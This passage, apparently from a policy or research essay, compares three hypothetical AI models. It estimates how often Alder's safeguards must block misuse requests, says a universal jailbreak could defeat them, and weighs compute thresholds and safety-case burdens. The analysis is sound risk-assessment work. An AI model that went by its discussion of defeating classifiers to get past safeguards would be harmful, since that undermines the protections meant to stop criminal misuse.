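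Alder's result is less sensitive. The criminal would have an even chance only if Alder's safeguards blocked fewer than about 41 percent of requests. A universal jailbreak could still cause that, and with no safeguards the criminal's chance would be 71 percent.

Lowering the compute threshold to the European level of 10²⁵ would select all three models, which avoids missing Birch or Cedar. But reviewers would still not know which risks to examine in each. In a safety case, Alder's developer would mainly have to show that its classifiers withstand determined attackers, and Cedar's would have to do the same for biology. Birch's developer could not rely on safeguards and would have to show that ordinary companies can withstand 250 attempts to break in.
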